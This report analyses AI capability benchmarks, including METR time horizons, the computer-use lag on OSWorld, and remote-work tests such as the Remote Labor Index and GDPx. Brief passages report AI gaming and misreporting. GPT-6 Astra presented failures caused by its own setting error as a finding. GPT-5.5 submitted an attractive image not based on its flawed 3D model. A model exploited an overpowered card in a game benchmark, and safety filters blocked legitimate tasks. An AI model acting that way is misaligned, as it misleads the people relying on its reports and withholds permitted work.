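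In July 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs and achieved far fewer objectives than an expert, who achieved 20. This was partly because they managed fatigue badly. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with 0.6 for the expert and 3.5 for random play. The models also tried few different decks. Even a detailed strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

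Epoch concluded that models "remain fairly limited by their training distributions", meaning the range of tasks they were trained on. That would support the contingent view, but the result didn't last.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now reports that the best models usually score above the median of the 13 people who completed the same test, and occasionally match the best of them. To measure learning, Epoch compares a model's score after eight practice games with its score without practice. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was achieving five more objectives with practice, and other leading models two or three more. An outside audit had argued that the note-taking arrangements might hide how much models could learn, so the true gains may be larger.

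Part of the sudden improvement came from GPT-6 Astra exploiting one very powerful card, which gave it a perfect score in more than half of its attempts, according to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's list of that researcher's reports. The best human player had used the card too, and Epoch has since banned it. The gains from practice at least show that models can now improve at an obscure game by keeping notes.

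This makes the failure in July weak evidence for the contingent world, since three months of ordinary model releases reversed it. But it isn't clear that the reversal supports the deep world. Keeping useful notes also helps with multi-day programming jobs, so companies have strong commercial reasons to train for it. ARC Prize noticed that GPT-6 Astra kept unusually precise notes in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, recording objects, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand of its own. Training this one habit could have raised scores on both sets of games and on long coding tasks without changing the models' other abilities.

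## Computer use measured in human working time

Measuring how far computer use lags behind mathematics or coding requires a common unit for the different skills, which correlations and training experiments don't provide. METR's time horizon uses human working time as that unit. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. It resembles item response theory, except that the difficulty of a task comes from timing people instead of from the models' own scores:

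chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time people need for the task, h is the model's horizon, and the slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's average slope is about 0.6. At that slope, a model with a one-hour horizon should complete 77% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

The formula also gives horizons for higher reliability. At a slope of 0.6, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Kwa and colleagues' study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. At the same slope, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour would have a 99% horizon of about 18 seconds, but nobody can measure 99% horizons well. METR (2026) estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks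 in each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty.

Unlike a correlation, a horizon shows the level that AI has reached at a skill, such as two-minute tasks or two-hour ones.

### Timing people

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes people 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster takes 8 hours.

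METR timed people who had about five years of relevant experience on average, and paid them bonuses for succeeding and for being quick. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts, so if one person finishes in 30 minutes and another in two hours, the task counts as one hour.

Task length predicted difficulty well. The models' average success rate on a task had a correlation of −0.91 with the logarithm of the human time, so longer tasks were generally harder. But tasks of similar length can differ in difficulty for a given model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeds at around a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

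The times also depend heavily on who does the work. When METR tried its method on problems in its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. METR's horizons are closer to what a newcomer could do in a given time than to what an experienced employee could.

### Nine benchmarks in 2025

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to nine existing benchmarks. METR ran almost no new tests. It combined published scores with whatever it could find out about how long people take, and the quality of this information varied a great deal:

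| Benchmark | Source of the human times | AI horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Two experts' own records for each question | In a group at 50 to 200 minutes or more |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | The exam's time limit of 180 minutes for 15 problems | Same group |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | One researcher's memory of practising for job interviews | Same group |
| OSWorld (desktop work) | Length of recorded demonstrations | 40 to 100 times shorter |
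| WebArena (browser work) | Public records of people doing the tasks | 40 to 100 times shorter |

Horizons in the first group were doubling every two to six months. Computer-use horizons were growing at a similar rate from a much lower level.

For OSWorld, METR had only overall scores, so it could not estimate the slope and assumed the usual 0.6. A simplified version of its calculation treats every task as having the median length. Epoch AI put that median at about 112 seconds in spring 2025, when the best agent scored 42.5%. People succeeded at only 72.36% of the tasks, and METR lengthened the times to allow for this:

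112 / 0.7236 = 155 seconds

A score of 42.5% is below half, so the horizon is below 155 seconds, and the formula puts it at 109 seconds, or 1.8 minutes. At about the same time, the best models had horizons of one to two hours on software tasks.

### From a fifty-fold gap to a two-year lag

A ratio of 50 sounds enormous, but exponential growth covers it fairly quickly. The lag is the number of doublings in the ratio multiplied by the time each one takes:

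lag = log₂(50) × 4 months = 5.6 × 4 months ≈ 23 months

METR therefore described computer use as about two years behind. This estimate changes little with the size of the gap, since a 40-fold gap gives a lag of 21 months and a 100-fold gap gives 27. It depends much more on the speed of progress. With the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, a 50-fold gap would be a lag of more than three years.

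The lag is the time computer use needs to reach the level software has today. It is not an estimate of when computer use will catch up. If both horizons double every four months, a computer-use horizon of 2 minutes grows to 32 minutes in 16 months, while a software horizon of 100 minutes grows to almost 27 hours and is still 50 times as long.

METR did not know whether computer use would speed up and close the gap, or stagnate.

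### What happened next

The table gives scores of leading models on OSWorld and its corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, with the horizons that the simplified calculation implies.

| Model | Released | Score | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | Spring 2025 | 42.5% | 1.8 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 66.3% | 5.6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 72.7% | 8 minutes |
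| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 75.0% | 9 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 78.7% | 12 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 86.0% | 21 minutes |

The Opus 4.5 score comes from Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, the Opus 4.6 score from LLM Stats, and the GPT-5.5 score from gentic.news' *GPT-5.5*.

The implied horizon doubled about three and a half times in roughly 14 months, or once every four months. This is very close to the rate METR had found for software. In spring 2025, Epoch AI predicted that scores would pass 85% by the end of the year, but Opus 4.5 was still at 66.3%.

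Models' time horizons appear to be much shorter for computer use than for software, even though models passed the human score of about 72% on OSWorld in early 2026. OSWorld tasks take people only about two minutes. Over the same period, software horizons grew from hours to days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which uses 228 tasks, gives Opus 4.5 a software horizon of 320 minutes, about 57 times its implied horizon on OSWorld. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives Opus 4.6 a software horizon of about 12 hours, which is about 90 times its implied horizon on OSWorld.

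The lag hardly changed either. In METR's updated results, the software horizon is about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, from May 2024, and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. If software horizons had grown at a steady pace between the two, they would have passed 21 minutes in autumn 2024, about 20 months before Fable 5 reached the same length on the desktop.

Less evidence is available about WebArena performance after GPT-5.4's score of 67.3%, although OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as setting "a new frontier on computer and browser use".

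These calculations become less reliable as scores rise. If the true slope on OSWorld were 0.3 instead of 0.6, Fable 5's horizon would be almost three hours, and if it were 1.2, about 7 minutes. The 2025 estimate for UI-TARS-1.5 is much more reliable, because a score near 50% puts the horizon close to the length of the tasks, whatever the slope. The same two slopes give 1.3 and 2.2 minutes.

### Longer desktop tasks

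OSWorld 2.0 is a better guide for current models because its tasks are much longer. It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* lists examples such as submitting a reimbursement claim in an expenses system and filling out a student visa application.

Claude Opus 4.8 completed about 20.6% of these tasks in full, which implies a horizon of about 20 minutes. Claude Fable 5.1's strict score of 41.7% implies about 65 minutes. Because this score is fairly close to 50%, the estimate only falls to 44 minutes with a slope of 0.3 and rises to 79 minutes with a slope of 1.2. Some of the improvement over Opus 4.8 may be due to Anthropic's changes to the tasks and the grading.

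By that time, software horizons had grown to about a working week. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. A 40-hour working week is about 37 times Fable 5.1's horizon of 65 minutes.

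This would put the gap just below the range METR found in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a one-hour horizon on software tasks about a year and a half before Fable 5.1 reached one on desktop tasks, so the lag may have shrunk by a few months, but both horizons are too uncertain to be sure.

### What held computer use back

In 2024, computer-use agents appeared to fail mainly because they clicked inaccurately. METR cites the original OSWorld paper, which found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the 550 failures it examined. The agents often described a detailed and correct plan, then clicked in the wrong place. In the image version of the box-searching test, Grok 4.1 Fast guessed at boxes that did not exist, which looks like a similar weakness.

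One remedy, described in XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, was to have a general model plan the task and a second model find the right point on the screen. This makes sense only if planning and locating buttons are partly separate skills, at least for the models of that time.

METR found that time horizons were about as short on WebArena as on OSWorld, even though agents in WebArena can read a web page as structured text instead of as an image. Difficulty with clicking therefore can't have been the only obstacle. Agents may also have had poor tools for controlling a browser, or too little practice at carrying out many steps in order.

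By mid-2026, general models could handle the visual part of short tasks without an accessibility tree, which is a text description of the buttons and menus on the screen. Yutori lists Fable 5, which scored 86.0% with at most 100 steps per task, among the agents that don't receive one.

On longer tasks, the difficulty now seems to be getting every part right. OSWorld 2.0 has an average of about 27 checks per task. Fable 5.1 earned 77.9% of the available credit and fully completed 41.7% of tasks. If it had passed each of 27 checks independently with a probability of 77.9%, it would have fully completed only about 0.1% of tasks, so its failures must be concentrated in certain tasks. For instance, an agent that misreads the instructions on an expense claim may fail many of that task's checks.

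Speed probably limits AI computer use less than it once did. Steel.dev reports that GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task on a subset of OSWorld 2.0, less than half the human median for the full set. Astra earned 72.6% of the credit on that subset.

### When a script can do the task

OSWorld was meant to test whether an agent can operate ordinary programs, but a model that codes well can sometimes avoid using them. To add monthly totals to the spreadsheet in the earlier example, a person would select cells and type a formula, while an agent could change the file directly with a few lines of Python. Both methods pass because the scoring script checks only the finished file.

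An employer may not mind whether an agent completes a desktop task by writing code or by using the screen, but the method greatly affects how well OSWorld can measure computer use separately from coding. When agents write code to solve the tasks, OSWorld partly measures coding, and its correlation with coding benchmarks rises even if models have become no better at using a screen.

The official leaderboard records whether an agent could act through code. Fable 5 could not, which is good evidence that its 86.0% reflects real use of the screen, mouse and keyboard. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an agent with only a mouse and keyboard can still open a terminal on the Linux desktop and type a script. XLANG Lab publishes the recorded sessions behind its verified results, so researchers can check how often this happens.

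Scores also depend on how testers set up the agent. Wizwand lists GPT-5.2 at 8.6% on OSWorld-Verified, while OpenAI reports 47.3% for the same model. In the simplified calculation, these scores correspond to horizons of about 10 seconds and more than 2 minutes, a gap of almost four doublings. At METR's rate of growth, that many doublings would take more than a year, so a different setup can look like more than a year of progress.

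### How reliable the gap is

The largest doubt is whether the human times are comparable. METR timed skilled professionals who had never seen the code before, while the OSWorld times come from recorded demonstrations. If one group was much quicker than the other relative to an ordinary worker, part of the gap comes from the choice of people. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff, and a mismatch of that size would equal 9 to 17 months of lag. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since computer use was far behind on both OSWorld and WebArena, but the figure of 50 could easily be several times too high or too low.

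Even METR's software horizons are less certain than their growth trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to about five months of lag in the comparison with computer use.

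The latest software horizons are especially uncertain. METR warns that its 228-task suite is unreliable above 16 hours, and it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, but Faisal notes that the human completion times for these are mostly estimates.

Equal ratios of time may not be equal steps in difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used data from METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty rises with task length, without fixing the relationship in advance. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller increase in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in time.

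Nearly all the progress on OSWorld took place within that easy range. Nguyen and Fithian studied software tasks, and desktop tasks may differ. If desktop tasks follow the same pattern, the rise from 1.8 to 21 minutes was a smaller achievement than it looks, and the next few doublings could take longer. But software horizons crossed the same range quickly in 2024 and then kept growing, which is some reason to expect computer use to do so too.

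In some domains, length is so weakly related to difficulty that a time horizon has no clear meaning. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. By extrapolation, its success rate would fall below half only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. That figure doesn't represent 16 hours of work, because the questions are not much harder when the video is longer. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if the slope is below 0.25 for more than half of the models.

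Nobody knows whether OSWorld would pass this test, because METR had no scores for individual tasks. METR put collecting those scores for OSWorld, WebArena and other benchmarks at the top of its list of further experiments. Scores on OSWorld 2.0, which has longer tasks, are far lower than on the original, which is some evidence that longer desktop tasks are harder. But the newer tasks may also be harder for reasons unrelated to length.

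### Large gaps with parallel growth

Evidence since 2025 shows computer use improving at about the same pace as software tasks and staying one and a half to two years behind. This fits neither the rapid catch-up nor the stagnation that METR considered possible. Skills can therefore differ widely in level while improving at similar rates.

METR estimated slower progress in driving, where the distance Tesla's software could cover without a person taking over was doubling about every 20 months. If time horizons on software tasks double every 4 months, they grow 32-fold while that driving distance doubles.

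## What benchmark scores say about remote work

Clients and employers pay for finished work, and most of it requires several skills at once. AI automates a piece of remote work when the client or employer would accept the AI's result without asking a person to redo or fix it.

What benchmark scores show about remote work depends partly on how large a piece of work they test. A task has clear instructions and a single result, such as matching a month's bank payments to invoices. A project is a full commission, such as preparing a shop's accounts for the year. A job has no fixed end. For example, a bookkeeper works with the same clients for years, notices when a supplier starts charging twice, and decides what to do next. Most benchmarks consist of tasks, and a few newer ones use projects. Evidence about whole jobs comes mainly from case studies, such as Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent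 owns and runs. Epoch AI expects many more tests of this kind.

### Four tests built on paid work

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes closest to work that someone has paid for. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) recruited experienced freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past projects. Each of the 240 projects includes a brief, the files needed for the work, and the professional's finished product. One project was a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds, and another was a new arrangement of "Singing in the Rain". The average project took 29 hours and cost $633. The medians are lower, at 11.5 hours and $200, because a few projects were very large.

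Human graders compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three people now judge each project by majority vote, with 94.4% agreement.

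The best agent automated 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% by July 2026, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. In the same comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%, about one project more than GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%, and Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%.

Some of the early progress came from better testing conditions. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise their work, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best score has doubled about every three months, but this pace cannot last because two more doublings would take the score past 100%.

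OpenAI's GDPval covers more kinds of work, but its tasks are smaller. Experts wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. The tasks take professionals about seven hours on average. Other experts compare the AI's result with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that in February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, which compares models only with each other, so its scores don't show how AI compares with people.

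APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. They take experts about two hours on average. One task is to decide whether the data exposed in a security breach counts as personal data under European privacy law. The agent has to find the relevant documents among files from unrelated clients and projects. An AI model then checks the answer against a list of facts. The top score was 30% in February 2026. By late September, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the top score, 75.5%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Mercor, which built the test, revised it between those dates, so the scores may not be strictly comparable.

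The newest of the four is GDPx, which Kan, Megalaa and Patel introduced on 2 November in *GDPx* (2026). It covers eleven fields, including chip design, law, biology and software engineering. They chose fields in which they expect AI to earn the most money, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12%, and almost every model scored exactly zero in finance and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took the lead later that month, so the top score has probably risen.

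| Test | Number of tasks or projects | Where they come from | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 | Mostly freelancers' past projects | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| GDPval | 1,320 | Written by experts | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 480 | Written by professionals, then made harder for AI | 75.5% (September 2026) |
| GDPx | 206 | Made with 14 specialised data companies | 12% (early November 2026) |

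### Why the top scores range from 12% to 75%

Scores on GDPx and APEX-Agents differ mainly because of how hard the makers wanted their tests to be for current models. For GDPx, Kan and colleagues looked for tasks that models such as GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 solve less than 20% of the time, so a top score of 12% is roughly what they aimed for. Mercor also made its APEX-Agents tasks harder for AI, but did so before February 2026, and models have improved a great deal since. GDPx scores may also rise as models improve.

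The length of the work explains much less of the difference in scores. In February 2026, the top scores were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the RLI. APEX-Agents tasks take people the least time, but the top score on them was lower than on GDPval.

The kind of output matters more. About 90% of APEX-Agents tasks ask for a text answer, while most RLI projects ask for images, video, audio or 3D models. Mazeika and colleagues also left out some of the work that AI is best at, such as back-end programming (building the parts of a website that users don't see), because graders have to be able to inspect RLI results in a web viewer.

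Grading also affects what a percentage means. On GDPval, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score 57% rather than 100%, if 14% of comparisons were ties and the rest split evenly. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% therefore means that experts preferred its work more often than not, not that it could take over 74% of the tasks. A second freelancer would probably also score below 100% on the RLI, because their work would fall short of the first freelancer's on some projects.

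AI judges can give higher scores than people do. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the RLI and adjusted it until its average score matched that of human graders on older models. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while people scored them at 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The same inflation may not occur on APEX-Agents, because the facts on its lists are easier to check than the quality of an animation. But an answer can contain all the right facts and still need work before a client sees it.

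Kan and colleagues report that safety filters sometimes interfere with GDPx tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), which lowers the overall scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

These results don't rule out a single underlying ability, because under the ECI's formula the same level of capability produces a high score on an easy test and a low score on a hard one. The ranking of the models is more informative, and on GDPx it changes from field to field. In early November, Opus 5.5 led in quantitative trading, hardware design and chip design; Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology and software engineering; and GPT-6 Astra led in materials science and in research that could help AI improve itself.

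These leads may be partly luck. If the 206 tasks are evenly divided, each field has about 19, so a score of 12% means about two solved tasks, and solving one more could change which model leads. However, Kan and colleagues found that models from the same family sometimes have very similar strengths and weaknesses, which would be unlikely if the differences were only luck.

### Can a general index predict these results?

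Early research gave some reason to hope that benchmark scores could predict performance on remote work. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reduced the standard test scores of about 100 public models to a few principal components, then used these to predict other abilities. This method could predict GPT-4's scores on tests of AI agents from its scores on simpler tests that involved no agents. However, the agent tests of that time were far simpler than a freelance project.

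Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repair, at the beginning of 2026. They first predicted how a general rating of chatbots, based on people's votes, would rise with release date, and then predicted agents' scores from that rating. Opus 4.7, from April 2026, solved 83% in Epoch AI's comparison, and Fable 5 had reached 95.0% by June. Agents passed the predicted score a few months later than forecast, which is a good result for a prediction made a year ahead.

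Ho and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about the ECI by comparing their capability scale with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and tested it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science exam, explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath explained 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and a high figure is much easier to get with so few models.

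SWE-bench Verified scores predicted results on METR's tasks less accurately than guessing the average, even though those tasks also come mainly from software. The small number of models is probably part of the reason, but the result shows why someone might prefer an index to a single test, even one that looks relevant.

The fitted line is

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is capability on the paper's original scale, which uses smaller numbers than the published ECI. The table compares its results with METR's original measurements.

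| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | METR's original measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 minutes | About 9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | About 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours | 2 hours 17 minutes |

These models were available when Ho and colleagues fitted the line, so a later model is a fairer test. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 units of capability a year. At that rate, a model released a year after GPT-5 would have a capability of 3.20 and a predicted horizon of about 23 hours. GPT-6 Astra, released 13 months after GPT-5, has a horizon of about 40 hours. The prediction was too low by less than a factor of two, which is a small error for a quantity that grew more than tenfold in that time, though METR's measurements of such long tasks are uncertain.

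The 85% probably overstates how closely the two measures are related, because both rise with release date. METR's tasks are also mostly about software, so a good prediction of time horizons doesn't show that the ECI can predict success at animation or legal work.

There seems to be no published correlation between the ECI and either the RLI or GDPval. A rough check is possible with three models. GPT-5 has an ECI of 150 by definition and scored 1.7% on the RLI. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, gives ECIs of about 169 for GPT-6 Astra and 174 for Fable 5.2. If RLI scores follow the same S-shaped curve as other benchmarks, we can fit the curve to the first two models and predict the third:

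| Model | ECI | RLI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150 | 1.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 20.8% |
| Fable 5.2 | 174 | Predicted 35%, actual 41.3% |

This is encouraging, but the prediction is sensitive to the data behind it. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Epoch AI had earlier put GPT-6 Astra at 166. With that figure, the prediction for Fable 5.2 rises to 51%. GPT-5 was also tested under the earlier, less favourable conditions, which makes the curve look steeper than it is.

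A narrower test can miss a large change in how well a model does paid work. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 are only two points apart on OSWorld 2.1, but Fable 5.2 scores almost twice as high on the RLI. OSWorld 2.1 gives credit for partly finished tasks, and scores on it are already near the maximum, so it may not register the improvements that matter to a client. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for designing 3D objects and making animations in code. These strengths could explain much of the gap on the RLI, since so many RLI projects are visual.

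An index built from public benchmarks may also overrate some models. Mercor has added questions to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Five leading models score 83–89% on the original but 47–73% on Mercor's extended version. The new questions may be harder, but the models lost very different amounts, from about 14 points for Sonnet 5.5 to 38 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. This suggests that the models differ more in how well they handle unfamiliar questions than the original scores showed.

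### How one weak skill limits a project

Suppose that a project needs reading, reasoning, calculation and work in a graphical program. An agent succeeds at each of the first three 95% of the time and at the last 50% of the time. If the failures are independent and any one of them ruins the project, the chance of success is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 43%

A developer could improve the agent in either of two ways:

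| | First three skills | Last skill | Average of the four | Project succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 95% each | 50% | 84% | 43% |
| Better at its strong skills | 99% each | 50% | 87% | 49% |
| Better at its weak skill | 95% each | 80% | 91% | 69% |

The first improvement removes four fifths of the failures in reading, reasoning and calculation, yet the agent still fails at about half of its projects. Even perfect scores on those three skills would raise the success rate only to 50%. Benchmarks of these strong skills would show impressive progress that clients would hardly notice.

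Agents with the same average success rate can also complete different shares of their projects. An agent with a success rate of 84% at all four skills has the same average as the original agent but completes 49% of its projects instead of 43%. For a given average, an agent completes fewer projects as its skills become more uneven. An agent with three perfect skills and one at 35% also has the same average, but completes only 35% of its projects.

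Failures are probably correlated in practice. A confusing brief might cause an agent to misread the instructions, reason badly and choose the wrong menu in the same project. If failures cluster like this, more projects will have no failures than if failures were independent. But the overall success rate still cannot exceed that of the weakest skill, which is 50% for the original agent.

The more serious objection is that an agent can often avoid its weak skill. If it can't draw a chart by clicking through a program, it may write a few lines of code that draw the same chart. Suppose that code rescues 60% of the cases in which the agent would have failed in the graphical program. The success rate for that step rises to

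0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80%

and the project succeeds 69% of the time, as in the last row of the table, even though the agent has become no better at using the program. In this case, progress in coding is worth much more than the simple multiplication suggests. A forecaster who waited for better clicking would expect automation too late.

For the July Remote Labor Index (RLI) results, the Center for AI Safety ran the models in coding agents and added a tool for operating the screen. Fable 5.2 can produce animations and videos with sound by writing code. Tests of mouse and keyboard skills could therefore underestimate how much design work an agent can finish.

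Substitution has limits, though. One RLI project requires a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, malformed 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on the model. A client who needed both would have to reject the work. According to the Center for AI Safety, AI in July also still couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it, although neither task takes a skilled person long.

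The two views can both be right about different projects. A model that codes well may be able to produce a file another way if the client cares only about the finished file. But when the work itself requires seeing, listening or reacting quickly, the model's weakest skill limits how well it can do the job.

### From a project to a job

In the first RLI results, Scale Labs found poor-quality work, such as childlike drawings, in 45.6% of the agents' failed projects and incomplete work, such as a video that stopped too early, in 35.7%. Smaller shares had corrupt or wrongly formatted files, or inconsistencies, such as a house that changed shape between two views. Some projects failed in more than one way. Better checking would prevent many of these failures, and the July tests included a second agent to do this.

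The Center for AI Safety grouped the RLI projects by how long they had taken people and found that the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. METR's method assumes that success rates fall as tasks get longer. An agent can produce some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but still fail at a short transcription. A time horizon would therefore have no clear meaning for these projects, even though it works well for software.

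This also limits attempts to extend time horizons to new kinds of work. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates the difficulty of tasks from AI models' scores and then converts difficulty into human working time, which avoids the expense of timing people on every new benchmark. The conversion is useful only where tasks that are harder for AI also take people longer, which isn't the case for the RLI projects.

METR gives three reasons even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do every job. First, its horizons describe the work of a newcomer rather than an experienced employee. Second, they come mainly from software tasks, and horizons probably differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. Third, most jobs require dealing with other people and meeting goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and their performance dropped substantially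 when it judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

Brand and Burnham point out that in GDPval, APEX-Agents and the RLI, the agent receives one set of instructions and delivers one result, without asking the client questions or revising a draft after feedback. The RLI also left out projects that require direct contact with clients, such as tutoring. Therefore, even if agents scored very high on these tests, people would delegate more tasks to AI and spend more time planning and checking, much as many programmers already do.

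A job also requires an agent to succeed repeatedly. If an agent prepares a shop's monthly accounts correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has a 54% chance of getting through a year without a mistake. At 69%, the chance is about 1%. These figures would greatly understate the usefulness of an agent that later noticed its own mistakes, as human bookkeepers often do.

A test using Epoch AI's own work shows the difference between useful help and automation. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues note that the models may have met the easier requirements first, so they don't take the score to mean that the models are 65% of the way to doing the work. A person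 would still have had to revise or reject every result.

The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. Astra has excellent technical skills in this field, but neither a coding test nor a desktop test would have predicted this mistake of judgment.

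But work can move quickly from the second category to the first. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Even so, Hong found that in November newer models fell short of the standard for an employee.

### What a forecaster should track

A forecaster who believes that one ability underlies benchmark scores can rely mostly on the ECI. It takes little work to produce because it combines existing results, and it can keep tracking progress after individual benchmarks saturate. It is also well suited to detecting changes of pace. In simulated data, Epoch AI could detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. But the forecaster still has to find out what a given score means for paid work, and Epoch AI considers it an open question whether a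 one-point gain translates into revenue. Comparing the ECI with each new set of RLI results would show whether the relation between them holds.

If abilities differ by domain, a forecaster should choose tests close to the occupation being forecast. In September, GPT-6 Astra led on both the general index and Epoch's mathematics index, but that is weak evidence of its bookkeeping ability. Mercor's accounting test is more relevant because its tasks use accounting software, spreadsheets and PDF documents. Opus 5.5 has the top score, at 61.8%, and GPT-6 Astra scores 57.9%. Each score has a margin of error of about four points, so their order is uncertain.

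Even if the slowest skill decides the outcome, it is hard to identify that skill. The Center for AI Safety said in July that agents were weakest at operating professional software, while Hong and colleagues' results suggest that the main weakness is judgment. The slowest skill may differ between an architect's office and a research institute, and it can change when developers fix the current weakness. In the four-skill example, once the last skill passes 95%, the other three become the weak ones. If the slowest skill does decide the outcome, tests that count only complete successes are the most useful, because partial credit can hide the one step that makes the work unusable.

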